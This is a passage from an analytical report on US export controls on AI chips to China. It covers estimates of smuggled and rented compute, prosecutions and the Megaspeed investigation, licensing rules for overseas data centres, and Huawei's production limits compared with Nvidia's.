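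In a separate check based on customs records, Juniewicz (*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. One possible reason is that exporters hid the servers' destination from Malaysian customs, while importers declared them honestly to Chinese customs because importing restricted servers breaks American rules but not necessarily Chinese ones. At about $300,000 per eight-chip server, the $3.2 billion gap would equal about 85,000 chips.

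The gap may also have an innocent explanation, as with the gallium data. If a server is made in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong, China could record it as an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records it as an export to Hong Kong.

For an older estimate, CNAS (2025), an American think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Listings that gave the seller's stock averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for separate cards. This implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Two dealers may advertise the same chips, and some dealers may not have any.

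In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, the highest of the recent figures. That is enough power for about 1.1 million H100s, if each needs about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling. The figure is within Epoch AI's range but well above its median. It is also more recent than Epoch AI's estimate, so it may include chips that arrived in 2026.

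These methods have different weaknesses, and all of them point to large-scale smuggling. Several hundred thousand chips is a reasonable estimate, but the median of 660,000 could easily be wrong by half.

### What have prosecutors shown?

American prosecutors have brought cases over only part of this trade. The Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) said the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of chips. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four federal cases in which shell companies and false paperwork hid the chips' real destination.

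The cases vary greatly in size and in how much prosecutors have proved:

- In Texas, the company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025. The scheme involved at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, including some that never left the United States.
- In Florida, prosecutors charged four people in November 2025 over 400 A100s that allegedly went to China and two further shipments that agents stopped.
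- In New York, prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro in March 2026. They allege that a Southeast Asian company bought $2.5 billion worth of servers as part of the scheme, and that at least $510 million worth went on to China within a few weeks. Super Micro itself is not a defendant.
- A more recent case concerns a Chinese national and 917 allegedly smuggled servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. If each held eight chips, that would be about 7,300 chips.

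At $30,000 a chip, the whole Texas scheme amounts to about 5,300 chips, less than 1 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate. The New York case could account for far more, but the charges have not been proven.

The guilty pleas are evidence of AI chip smuggling, although they do not show that Nvidia knew where the chips were going. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had spent years insisting that there was no such evidence, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026).

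The joint statement also says the administration has increased export-control penalties eighteen-fold compared with the Biden years. That figure covers all export-control cases, and a few large settlements could account for most of the increase, so it is weak evidence of a chip smuggler's chance of getting caught.

### The Megaspeed investigation

The most prominent suspected case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. Grunewald reports that the company bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. American officials suspect that it also diverted chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and no court or government agency has publicly found that it diverted chips there.

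According to the joint statement, Commerce asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed in May 2025, the year after it began investigating, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June. The officials who inspected Megaspeed that month also interviewed its chief executive, but the statement does not give their findings. The Justice Department's criminal investigation was still open in November 2026.

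BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List on 25 November 2026. It cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diversion, but did not say diversion had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). The seven companies now need a licence for any item under US export rules, and BIS will refuse applications by default.

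The listing came 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. Until then, other suppliers could still have sold Megaspeed equipment if the sales met the existing rules. The listing does not by itself recover the chips Megaspeed already has.

Singapore and Malaysia are investigating different questions. Singapore investigated whether false declarations were made about servers shipped through the country to Malaysia and possibly onward, ABC News reports. Its police found no offence, but inquiries continue, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Malaysia's trade ministry and customs are investigating whether Megaspeed's local unit, Speedmatrix, re-exported any chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026).

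A company can break American export rules without breaking Singaporean law, so the Singapore police's conclusion does not clear Megaspeed in the United States. Tom's Hardware reports that the company has announced an audit to account for all its restricted chips. A complete count that outsiders could verify would help show whether chips were diverted, but it would not answer every question about the purchases.

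One of those questions is who controls the company. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent was Chinese, it needed a licence for advanced chips even if they all stayed in Malaysia. If it was independent and kept the chips where it said, renting them to Alibaba was legal before November 2026. Grunewald calls the company "nominally Singaporean", and the Entity List gives "7Road International", which shares its name with a Chinese games company, as an alias. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses trade and corporate records to trace the ownership of a $4.6 billion chip importer already under American scrutiny. None of this is an official finding about Megaspeed's parent.

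### Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies

The headquarters test, in force since November 2023, should make purchases by Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries the easiest channel to control. The test applies to a Beijing company's Singapore subsidiary even if the subsidiary promises to keep the chips in Singapore.

The AI Diffusion Rule made the answer less clear by moving the headquarters test. In January 2025, BIS moved the requirement for the most powerful chips from the section of its regulations on end users to a new section that required licences worldwide. Four months later, BIS announced it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule's new requirements. The headquarters test was older than the Diffusion Rule, but its text was now in a provision that BIS was mostly not enforcing.

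An exporter could therefore read the announcement in two ways. On the narrow reading, only the worldwide requirement had lapsed, and a Chinese subsidiary in Singapore still needed a licence. On the broad reading, BIS was ignoring the whole provision, so the subsidiary could buy chips like any other Singaporean company. The difference mattered most in places such as Singapore and Germany, where ordinary buyers had not needed licences before the Diffusion Rule.

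On 31 May 2026, in response to recent questions from exporters, BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the 2023 requirement still applied to Chinese subsidiaries outside China. The requirement covers every destination outside the United States. BIS's promise not to enforce the worldwide rule applied only to buyers without a headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country covered by the test.

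The guidance was more lenient about chips already in use. It did not require genuine data-centre operators to stop using, storing, servicing or disposing of them "until further notice". This avoided a sudden shutdown of data centres whose owners may have misunderstood the rules, but it also let Chinese subsidiaries keep benefiting from purchases that should have been licensed. BIS did not offer a general amnesty, and it referred exporters to its procedure for reporting their own violations.

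The doubt lasted for more than a year, from May 2025 to May 2026, when demand for AI chips was very high. BIS did not say how many chips Chinese subsidiaries bought during that time. Some exporters may have taken the cautious view all along, so the requirement may still have had some effect.

BIS added Apex Enterprise Solutions in Singapore to the Entity List along with Megaspeed and other companies. Telecompaper's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary in chip crackdown* identifies Apex as an Alibaba subsidiary. If that is right, Apex already needed a licence for advanced AI chips under the headquarters test. The listing extends the requirement to ordinary American equipment.

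The headquarters test works less well for companies with Chinese owners but no Chinese parent company. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reports that two of Nvidia's customers in California are Chinese-owned. Buying chips inside the United States is not an export, so the purchases alone do not break export rules. If Chinese individuals own such a company directly, it counts as American-headquartered under the test and may also be able to buy chips for a data centre abroad on the same terms as Microsoft.

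### Computing rented from other countries

BIS concluded in a 2009 opinion, which it confirmed in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export. It based this on what the customer receives. A developer in Shanghai who rents a server in Johor, Malaysia, sends it data and gets back answers or a trained model. The server stays in Malaysia, so no controlled chip goes to China.

BIS applied similar reasoning to software. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a company could let foreign customers use a program on an American server if they could not download it and did not receive controlled code or technology. This made sense when the main worry was that customers might copy the software, but it suits AI less well because a developer training a model needs a chip's output more than the chip itself.

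Renting also let Chinese companies use Nvidia's B200 without the risk of smuggling it. They could not import the chip legally because it is too powerful for the case-by-case review that the H200 receives.

Nobody has an exact figure for how much they rented. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably provide almost half of China's AI computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total, including rented chips, at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Subtracting Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips from almost half of that total would leave roughly 600,000 to 700,000 rented. This figure is rough because it combines three uncertain estimates that may not cover the same chips or dates.

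The rental market could easily have supplied that much. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that of about 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025, about 9 million were available to rent. That figure excludes sales to China, sales to companies that do not offer cloud services, and capacity set aside for leading American AI labs. By the estimate above, Chinese companies used about 7 percent of the available capacity.

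### Can the November 2026 rule work?

The new licence requirement for data centres that serve Chinese companies should make renting on this scale much harder to hide. The limit of 12 million TPP equals about 758 H100s. To rent 650,000 H100-equivalents without licences, Chinese companies would have to spread them over about 860 data centres that do not work together. A few firms could do this with small clusters, but Alibaba could hardly run its main AI business that way.

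The rule requires a licence rather than imposing a ban, so much of its effect depends on how many applications BIS approves. It may also move some Chinese customers from Malaysian data centres to American ones. The rule does not cover American data centres, but the US government could inspect their records more easily. The House of Representatives has passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a Republican from New York, to extend export controls to remote access, ABC News reports, but the Senate has not.

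#### What an operator must know

A data-centre operator can count its own chips fairly easily, but finding out who uses them is harder because the rule covers indirect as well as direct access.

Suppose an operator in Johor rents 200 B200s to a developer in Shanghai. Their 7.2 million TPP is below the limit. The operator rents another 200 to a cloud company in Singapore, which resells them to the same developer. The developer now has access to 14.4 million TPP, and the operator may need a licence if it knows about the resale or is aware that a resale is highly probable.

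The operator therefore has to ask the Singaporean company who its customers are, and then find out who owns or controls them. The reseller may refuse, since a customer list is valuable to a competitor. If the operator accepts a vague answer from a reseller with obvious Chinese connections, BIS may argue that the operator knew enough. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the computing they provide to Chinese customers separate from the rest.

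Operators also need to know what a customer's software does, because the rule exempts software that recommends products or videos. Many cloud companies promise not to look at customers' data, though they can see how much power and network capacity a customer uses. Those measurements may reveal a long training run, but they would not reliably distinguish a video recommender from a chatbot.

The control also applies when an operator's customers change, even if the operator was not a party to the original export, so one check at the time of purchase is not enough.

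#### How much can BIS check?

In 2025, BIS had only one export control officer covering all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Dennis contrasts the hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips in the federal smuggling cases with BIS's small budget.

Megaspeed reportedly bought $4.6 billion worth of servers, which would be about 15,000 machines at $300,000 each. An inspector who spent two minutes on each would need more than 500 hours, or about 13 weeks of full-time work. Inspectors can check a sample instead, but they might miss a few hundred absent servers, and a buyer can move servers the day after the visit.

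Counting chips would not help with rented computing, because the chips are where they should be. An inspector would need contracts, payment records and logs of who used each machine. BIS has no general power to enter a foreign data centre and take these records, so it relies on the operator's consent or the local government's help.

The Senate is considering a proposal to have the Commerce Department track AI chips. BIS could detect diversion much more easily if chips reliably reported their location. Tracking would do little to stop Chinese users from renting chips abroad, since a chip in Johor reports the same location whether its user is in Kuala Lumpur or Shanghai.

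BIS can also use licensing to make operators cooperate. Most buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence for each purchase, so BIS can ask for customer records before it approves an order, which is much cheaper than sending an inspector later. Large operators that plan to expand will probably comply because they will need more licences. The threat of refusing future licences is weaker against a shell company that intends to buy once and disappear, and BIS also needs staff to review the applications properly.

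The rule is therefore likely to reduce open, large-scale renting by well-known Chinese companies more than it reduces smuggling or renting through resellers. It may even increase smuggling, since a Chinese developer that loses its rented cluster still needs computing power.

### Who bears the burden in Southeast Asia?

The country requirement falls most heavily on companies that are neither American nor Chinese. The table compares three companies that want to buy Nvidia B200s for a data centre in Malaysia:

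| | American company | Malaysian company | Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying chips for local customers | No licence; the exporter reports the sale | Licence | Licence; presumption of denial |
| Buying chips to rent a large cluster to a Chinese AI developer | Licence | Licence | Licence; presumption of denial |
| Checking who owns its customers | Required | Required | Required |

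The first row matters most for competition. If a Malaysian bank asks both an American and a Malaysian company to build it a cluster, the American company can promise a delivery date as soon as Nvidia has chips. The Malaysian company must also wait for a BIS licence, and its lenders must consider that it may never arrive. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) describes the result in Singapore as a two-tier system that favours Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

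A security argument for the difference is that American courts and regulators can reach a company's executives and records in the United States, which gives BIS more ways to punish it for lying. But an American headquarters does not show who the company's owners or customers are, as the two Chinese-owned companies in California illustrate. A long-established Malaysian telecoms company might pose less risk than a new American one, yet it faces more paperwork.

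Garekar also suggests that the crackdown could end the region's data-centre boom. That seems unlikely while the largest American cloud companies can still build there without licences for local business. More likely, those companies will gain a bigger share of the boom, and local operators that depended on Chinese tenants will lose revenue or sell.

Companies also object to the rule's details. In August, *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (Wang, 2026) noted that controls on remote use could add to Southeast Asian cloud providers' compliance work. BIS's disputed claims about past rentals are a more serious concern for operators that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions, because these operators could face penalties for arrangements they reasonably thought were legal.

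Singapore's government said it was studying the measure, talking to affected companies and exploring "trusted access" for Singaporean firms with American officials. It also said that it does not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get round other countries' export controls. Malaysia's trade ministry likewise said that the country welcomes data centres but "will not allow itself to be used to get around export controls", according to ABC News. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required its own permits for exports of American AI chips.

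Neither government wants to lose access to Nvidia's products, and the rule gives them another reason to cooperate. BIS threatens to penalise countries that tolerate evasion and says it may put the people and companies involved on the Entity List. These threats could persuade officials to investigate local companies more thoroughly, but they could also make governments reluctant to report problems that might bring penalties on the whole country.

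Garekar reports that, according to Singapore's home affairs ministry, the US Justice Department and the FBI gave its investigators little help despite repeated requests, especially over Super Micro. BIS depends on Singaporean officials to inspect companies such as Megaspeed, so a dispute over sharing evidence could weaken the new rule more than any formal objection to it.

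## How much computing power have chip controls kept from Chinese developers?

By the end of 2025, chip controls had probably denied Chinese developers between a fifth and a half of the computing power they would otherwise have had. Including smuggled and rented chips, these developers could use the equivalent of about 2.4 million H100s, or 12 percent of the world total. Without the controls, their share might plausibly have been 15 to 25 percent.

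American rules were only part of the reason the gap grew in 2026. BIS licensed hundreds of thousands of H200s for Chinese companies, but Chinese officials kept most of them out of the mainland.

### How much do Chinese developers have?

Published figures for China's share of the world's AI computing power run from 5 to 15 percent, mainly because researchers count different things. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of it at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That is less than any one of the largest American cloud companies owned, and the share had been falling. The figure includes chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei but excludes smuggled and rented ones.

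A second estimate is based on where the chips are. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs records and Chinese production data, and reported in October 2026 that 72 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) puts the Chinese share at 15 percent, but that is an older Epoch AI figure, which probably comes from a survey of known data centres that covered at most a fifth of world capacity.

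The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents in total, according to You (2026), in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. Combining that with the earlier estimates for smuggling and renting gives this picture for the end of 2025:

| Source | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought legally or made in China | 1.1 million | Just over 5% |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | 3% |
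| Chips rented abroad | About 650,000 | 3% |
| Total | 2.4 million (2.0 to 3.4 million) | 12% (10 to 17%) |

The range for the total reflects only the uncertainty about smuggling. The amount of computing power rented is even less certain, and the estimate of 650,000 used here is slightly below the lower bound of 670,000 in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, so the total is more likely to be too low than too high.

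Chinese data offer a rough check on the first row. Tao reports that the research firm IDC expected China to have 1,037 exaflops of AI computing power by the end of 2025. That equals about 1.05 million H100s, where an exaflop is a billion billion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The match with the first row may be partly luck, since IDC's figure could include some smuggled chips.

### Nvidia's legal sales to China

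Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025, before the US government began requiring licences for them. At about $12,000 each, that would be 380,000 chips. But an H20 has only 15 percent of an H100's peak speed, so together they added the equivalent of fewer than 60,000 H100s.

After that, Nvidia sold almost none. The US government soon reversed the restriction, but Chinese officials then discouraged purchases. Windows Central's *They're nanoseconds behind us* reports that in September China's internet regulator banned ByteDance, Alibaba and other large companies from buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market.

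Demand for the H200 was much stronger. At the end of 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million of them for 2026, at about $27,000 each. Deliveries took a long time to start:

- On 24 February 2026 a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Nvidia announced its first licence, for a small number, the next day.
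- In March Nvidia said it had licences for many Chinese customers and was restarting production, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Company Firing Up H200 Production for China* (2026).
- By May the United States had cleared sales to 10 Chinese companies, but Chinese officials had told companies to pause their orders and nothing had shipped, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*.
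- In July BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, said that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, as Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, reported.
- In August ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 each, according to Moon (2026), in *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*.
- On 17 November Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, but was no longer shipping them.

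$2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 H200s at $27,000 each. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion that quarter, so China accounted for about 2 percent of it.

Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) describes the company's new managers as more cautious about China. China's import limits may be enough to explain the halt, since Nvidia has little reason to ship more chips to customers who cannot take delivery.

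#### How far did Chinese officials limit purchases?

The Chinese government planned to let in far fewer chips than the United States had licensed. The American licences allowed each company up to 100,000 H200s, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, or up to 75,000, according to Blockport's *Nvidia H200 Licenses Approved but Shipments Blocked by China*. For 10 companies, the total would be 750,000 to 1 million chips. China planned to allow perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and each company had to state how many it wanted and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026).

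Officials wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck", as Feng (2026) put it in *Game-changer?*, and also to protect the market for Chinese chips, but these aims were hard to combine.

About 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong in early November, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Blockport reports that the American licences require buyers to use the chips in China, while Chinese regulators told companies to use them outside the mainland. Hong Kong may be the only place where companies can meet both requirements, since BIS counts it as part of China. But the city lacks the electricity to run that many chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

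The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. That many H200s would cost about $16 billion, nearly seven times the sales to China that Nvidia reported for the quarter. Distributors or Nvidia itself may still own most of them, or the two sources may have been wrong about the number.

Prices suggest that mainland developers wanted the chips. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that by late October a mainland seller was quoting roughly three times the previous year's price for an eight-chip H200 server, and a university had agreed to pay 437,350 yuan, about $65,000, for each of two H200 cards. One quote and one small purchase are thin evidence, but we would expect a price more than double Nvidia's if Chinese import approval was the immediate bottleneck.

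### What can Chinese chipmakers supply?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of AI chips, produced about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will produce about 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips would have as much computing power as about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, and Nvidia's own output that year would equal 23 million H100s. Huawei would produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6 percent at the end of Epoch AI's range most favourable to Huawei.

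Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025, Tom's Hardware reports, so about half, or 850,000, came from companies other than Huawei. Most of those chips are weaker than Huawei's. Alibaba's Zhenwu 810E, for example, is roughly comparable to Nvidia's H20 but has less than a quarter of the H20's memory speed, according to Tom's Hardware. If the non-Huawei chips were as fast as H20s on average, they would add about 130,000 H100-equivalents to the 2.4 million above.

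Huawei's main chip in 2026, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same processor and different memory:

| Chip | Peak speed on 8-bit numbers (trillion operations per second) | Memory speed (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 4,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | About 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | About 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 4,800 |
| Nvidia B300 | About 4,500 | 8,000 |

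The Ascend 950 does about half as many operations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. It probably does worse in practice, because developers find Huawei's software much harder to use than Nvidia's.

Huawei makes up for some of this by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips on one fast network, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and Huawei plans to link 8,192 by the end of 2026. But data between distant chips in Huawei's larger system passes through shared connections that can become congested, while every chip in Nvidia's rack can reach every other at full speed.

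#### Chipmaking tools and yields

Huawei relies on SMIC, China's leading foundry, which cannot buy ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines. SMIC instead uses older machines and prints each fine layer in several exposures, which is slower and costs more, and each extra exposure can misalign the pattern. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips fits about 224 million, and Epoch AI expects the ratio to stay near two until 2030.

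Yield, the share of dies that work, falls steeply as dies get larger. If defects are spread at random, a simple formula gives the share:

yield = e^(−D × A)

*D* is the number of defects per square centimetre and *A* is the die's area. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, about 26 percent of 665-square-millimetre dies would work, compared with 45 percent of 400-square-millimetre dies. Huawei shrank its dies by about this much between the Ascend 910C, which has two dies of about 665 square millimetres, and the 950, which has two of about 400. The 910C could use large dies because TSMC had reportedly made many of those dies, whereas Huawei now depends much more on SMIC.

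#### High-bandwidth memory

Memory is an even tighter limit than processor dies. Epoch AI breaks down Huawei's expected 2026 production by where the memory comes from:

| Chips | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese-made |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Samsung HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

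Only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese HBM. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before BIS restricted it in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, the main Chinese producer of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), to increase its monthly wafer starts for HBM from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. This would help Huawei, but Nvidia's chips are also improving. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese producers, and its chips provide 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte of memory. Together, these differences give Nvidia nearly 200 times as much computing power as Huawei can get using that HBM. By 2028 Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage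 in memory to shrink to 11 times and its advantage in computing power per gigabyte to grow to 9 times, for a combined advantage of about 100 times.

Smuggling could not close the gap in computing power between Huawei and Nvidia. Even if, in 2028, Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as it got from Chinese factories, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

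These ratios are somewhat better for Huawei when based on memory speed instead of arithmetic. By that measure, its output using Chinese memory rises from 1.4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 percent in 2028.

### What would have happened without controls?

In this comparison, "without controls" means that BIS never restricted AI chips in October 2022 or later, but that earlier restrictions stayed in place, including those that cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. Chinese companies would then have bought the same Nvidia chips as everyone else, with little need to smuggle chips and less reason to rent them abroad.

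Factories could not have made many more chips for them. AI chip production has become "a binding constraint" on building computing capacity, according to CNAS (2026), so most chips for Chinese buyers would have come out of someone else's order. It is therefore reasonable to keep the world total at 20 million H100-equivalents and change only China's share of it:

| China's share without controls | Computing power available | Shortfall from the controls |
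|---|---|---|
| 12% | 2.4 million | None |
| 15% | 3.0 million | 0.6 million (20%) |
| 20% | 4.0 million | 1.6 million (40%) |
| 25% | 5.0 million | 2.6 million (52%) |

The upper end comes from Nvidia, which said in November 2023 that China and other places newly subject to licences had supplied 20 to 25 percent of its data-centre revenue. Chinese customers could still buy the A800 and H800 for most of that year, so this is close to the share in an open market.

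But American companies' spending has since grown enormously, and Chinese companies might not have kept up. Private AI investment in the United States is about 12 times China's, according to King's College London. The controls may account for part of that gap, because investors might have put more into Chinese companies if they could have bought the best chips. A share of 15 to 20 percent seems most likely, which puts the shortfall at 0.6 to 1.6 million.

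If the high estimate for smuggling is right, Chinese developers already had 3.4 million H100-equivalents. In that case, the controls would not have reduced their computing power, assuming they would otherwise have had a 15 percent share.

The shortfall from 2026 is probably larger than this. Fifteen percent of Nvidia's output for the year would be about 3.5 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's production and the H200 sales add up to about 1 million. Even if smuggling, renting and other Chinese chipmakers supplied another million, Chinese developers would be 1.5 million short. The 600,000 H200s that Chinese officials kept in Hong Kong could have covered up to 40 percent of that.

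Those 600,000 are still connected with the controls, because the H20 ban and its reversal gave Chinese officials good reason not to let companies depend on a licence that BIS can withdraw.

#### Why the comparison is uncertain

Stockpiling delayed the effect of the controls. Chinese companies expected restrictions and bought chips and memory early, so in 2023 and 2024 the controls looked weaker than they were. Huawei's production in 2025 and 2026 still used foreign parts acquired before December 2024, so an estimate that stops at the end of 2025 misses most of the effect of the HBM controls.

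**Better algorithms** let developers do more with each chip. SemiAnalysis describes several ways Chinese companies adapted to having fewer chips. The companies might have found fewer of these methods if hardware had been plentiful, in which case a 40 percent shortfall in chips means a smaller shortfall in useful work. But Chinese labs publish many of their methods, and American developers can use them too, which limits how much they narrow the gap between the countries.

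It is also hard to tell how much state funding the controls prompted. China's National Venture Capital Guidance Fund, worth about $138 billion, invests in AI, chips and other technologies. Some of that money might not have gone to chipmakers without the controls. But in 2017, five years before the first chip controls, the government had already set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030.

### Training, serving users and model quality

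A shortage of chips affects these three things differently. Training a large model takes thousands of closely linked chips running for weeks, and one unreliable part can stop the whole job. Chinese chips have performed worst at training. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia chips.

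The largest Chinese data centres are also much smaller than the largest American ones. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Chinese labs can still train strong models by using most of their good chips for a few training runs. With enough H200s and other chips of that generation, they could build training clusters as capable as American ones for about 50 percent more money, according to the American think tank IFP.

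Serving users is easier to spread over many weaker chips than training is, and it has two stages. In the first, called prefill, the model processes the user's whole request at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In the second, called decode, it writes its answer one piece at a time, and for each piece it has to read a large part of its stored numbers from memory. If it reads 40 gigabytes per piece, it can produce at most 40 pieces a second for one user on an Ascend 950PR, 100 on a 950DT and 200 on a B300. Huawei therefore sells the 950PR for prefill and saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT.

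A provider can also serve many users in one batch each time a chip reads its memory. This makes better use of slow memory but tends to make each user wait longer. SemiAnalysis lists large batches among the ways Chinese companies have adapted. It also found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models still ran mostly on Western chips.

Chinese developers have described the shortage themselves:

- DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and not a lack of money.
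- Tencent told investors in November 2025 that it would spend less on equipment that year than planned because of the supply of AI chips.
- DeepSeek wrote in its report on V3.2, released in December 2025, that the model knew less about the world than the leading American ones because it had received less training computation.
- Lin Junyang, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research.

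The statements by Tencent and DeepSeek deserve more weight than a general complaint, because Tencent had to justify its spending to shareholders and DeepSeek tied its claim to a specific weakness in its own model. Still, a developer that is behind has some reason to blame its equipment.

The effect of chip controls is hardest to see in the quality of the best models. The gap between the top American and Chinese models narrowed from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in early 2023 to 2.7 points, according to figures from Stanford University's AI Index 2026 reproduced by the website *US vs China*. The figures are based on Arena, a leaderboard where users choose between two models' answers. These votes are a poor measure of performance on long, difficult tasks, where a model may use a lot of computing power.

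Even so, China's models have stayed much closer to America's in quality than its computing power, perhaps a seventh of America's, would suggest. Most AI chips, even in the United States, are not at the leading labs, as You points out, so a Chinese lab's disadvantage may be smaller than the national gap. Following a method that someone else has shown to work also takes less computing power than discovering it. This is consistent with Lin's complaint, since a lab that has to use its chips to serve customers can still release a good model but can try fewer new ideas.

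### Have the controls sped up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Jensen Huang argued for years that the controls would hand the Chinese market to Huawei, and he called conceding it "a disservice to our country" (quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). A lot of evidence supports his prediction. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell below 60 percent in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and Chinese chips are on track for nearly 90 percent of the high-end market in 2026, according to TrendForce (2026). Futurum's *Escape Velocity* reports that Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips rose from $340 million in late 2023 to $4.73 billion at the end of 2025.

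Chinese labs' use of Huawei's Ascend chips could also plausibly build on itself. Nvidia's software is good partly because the best AI labs have used it heavily and reported its faults. If Chinese labs have to use Ascend chips, they will do the same for Huawei, which can then fix its software and design better chips. Epoch AI takes this possibility seriously but thinks the process is at an early stage, since Chinese labs still choose Nvidia when they can.

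Market share is a misleading measure of self-sufficiency. With 880,000 H100-equivalents from Huawei and 89,000 H200s from Nvidia, Huawei alone would have a share of about 91 percent, even if Chinese developers wanted five times as many chips as they could get. Many of the chips counted as Chinese in 2025 also contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

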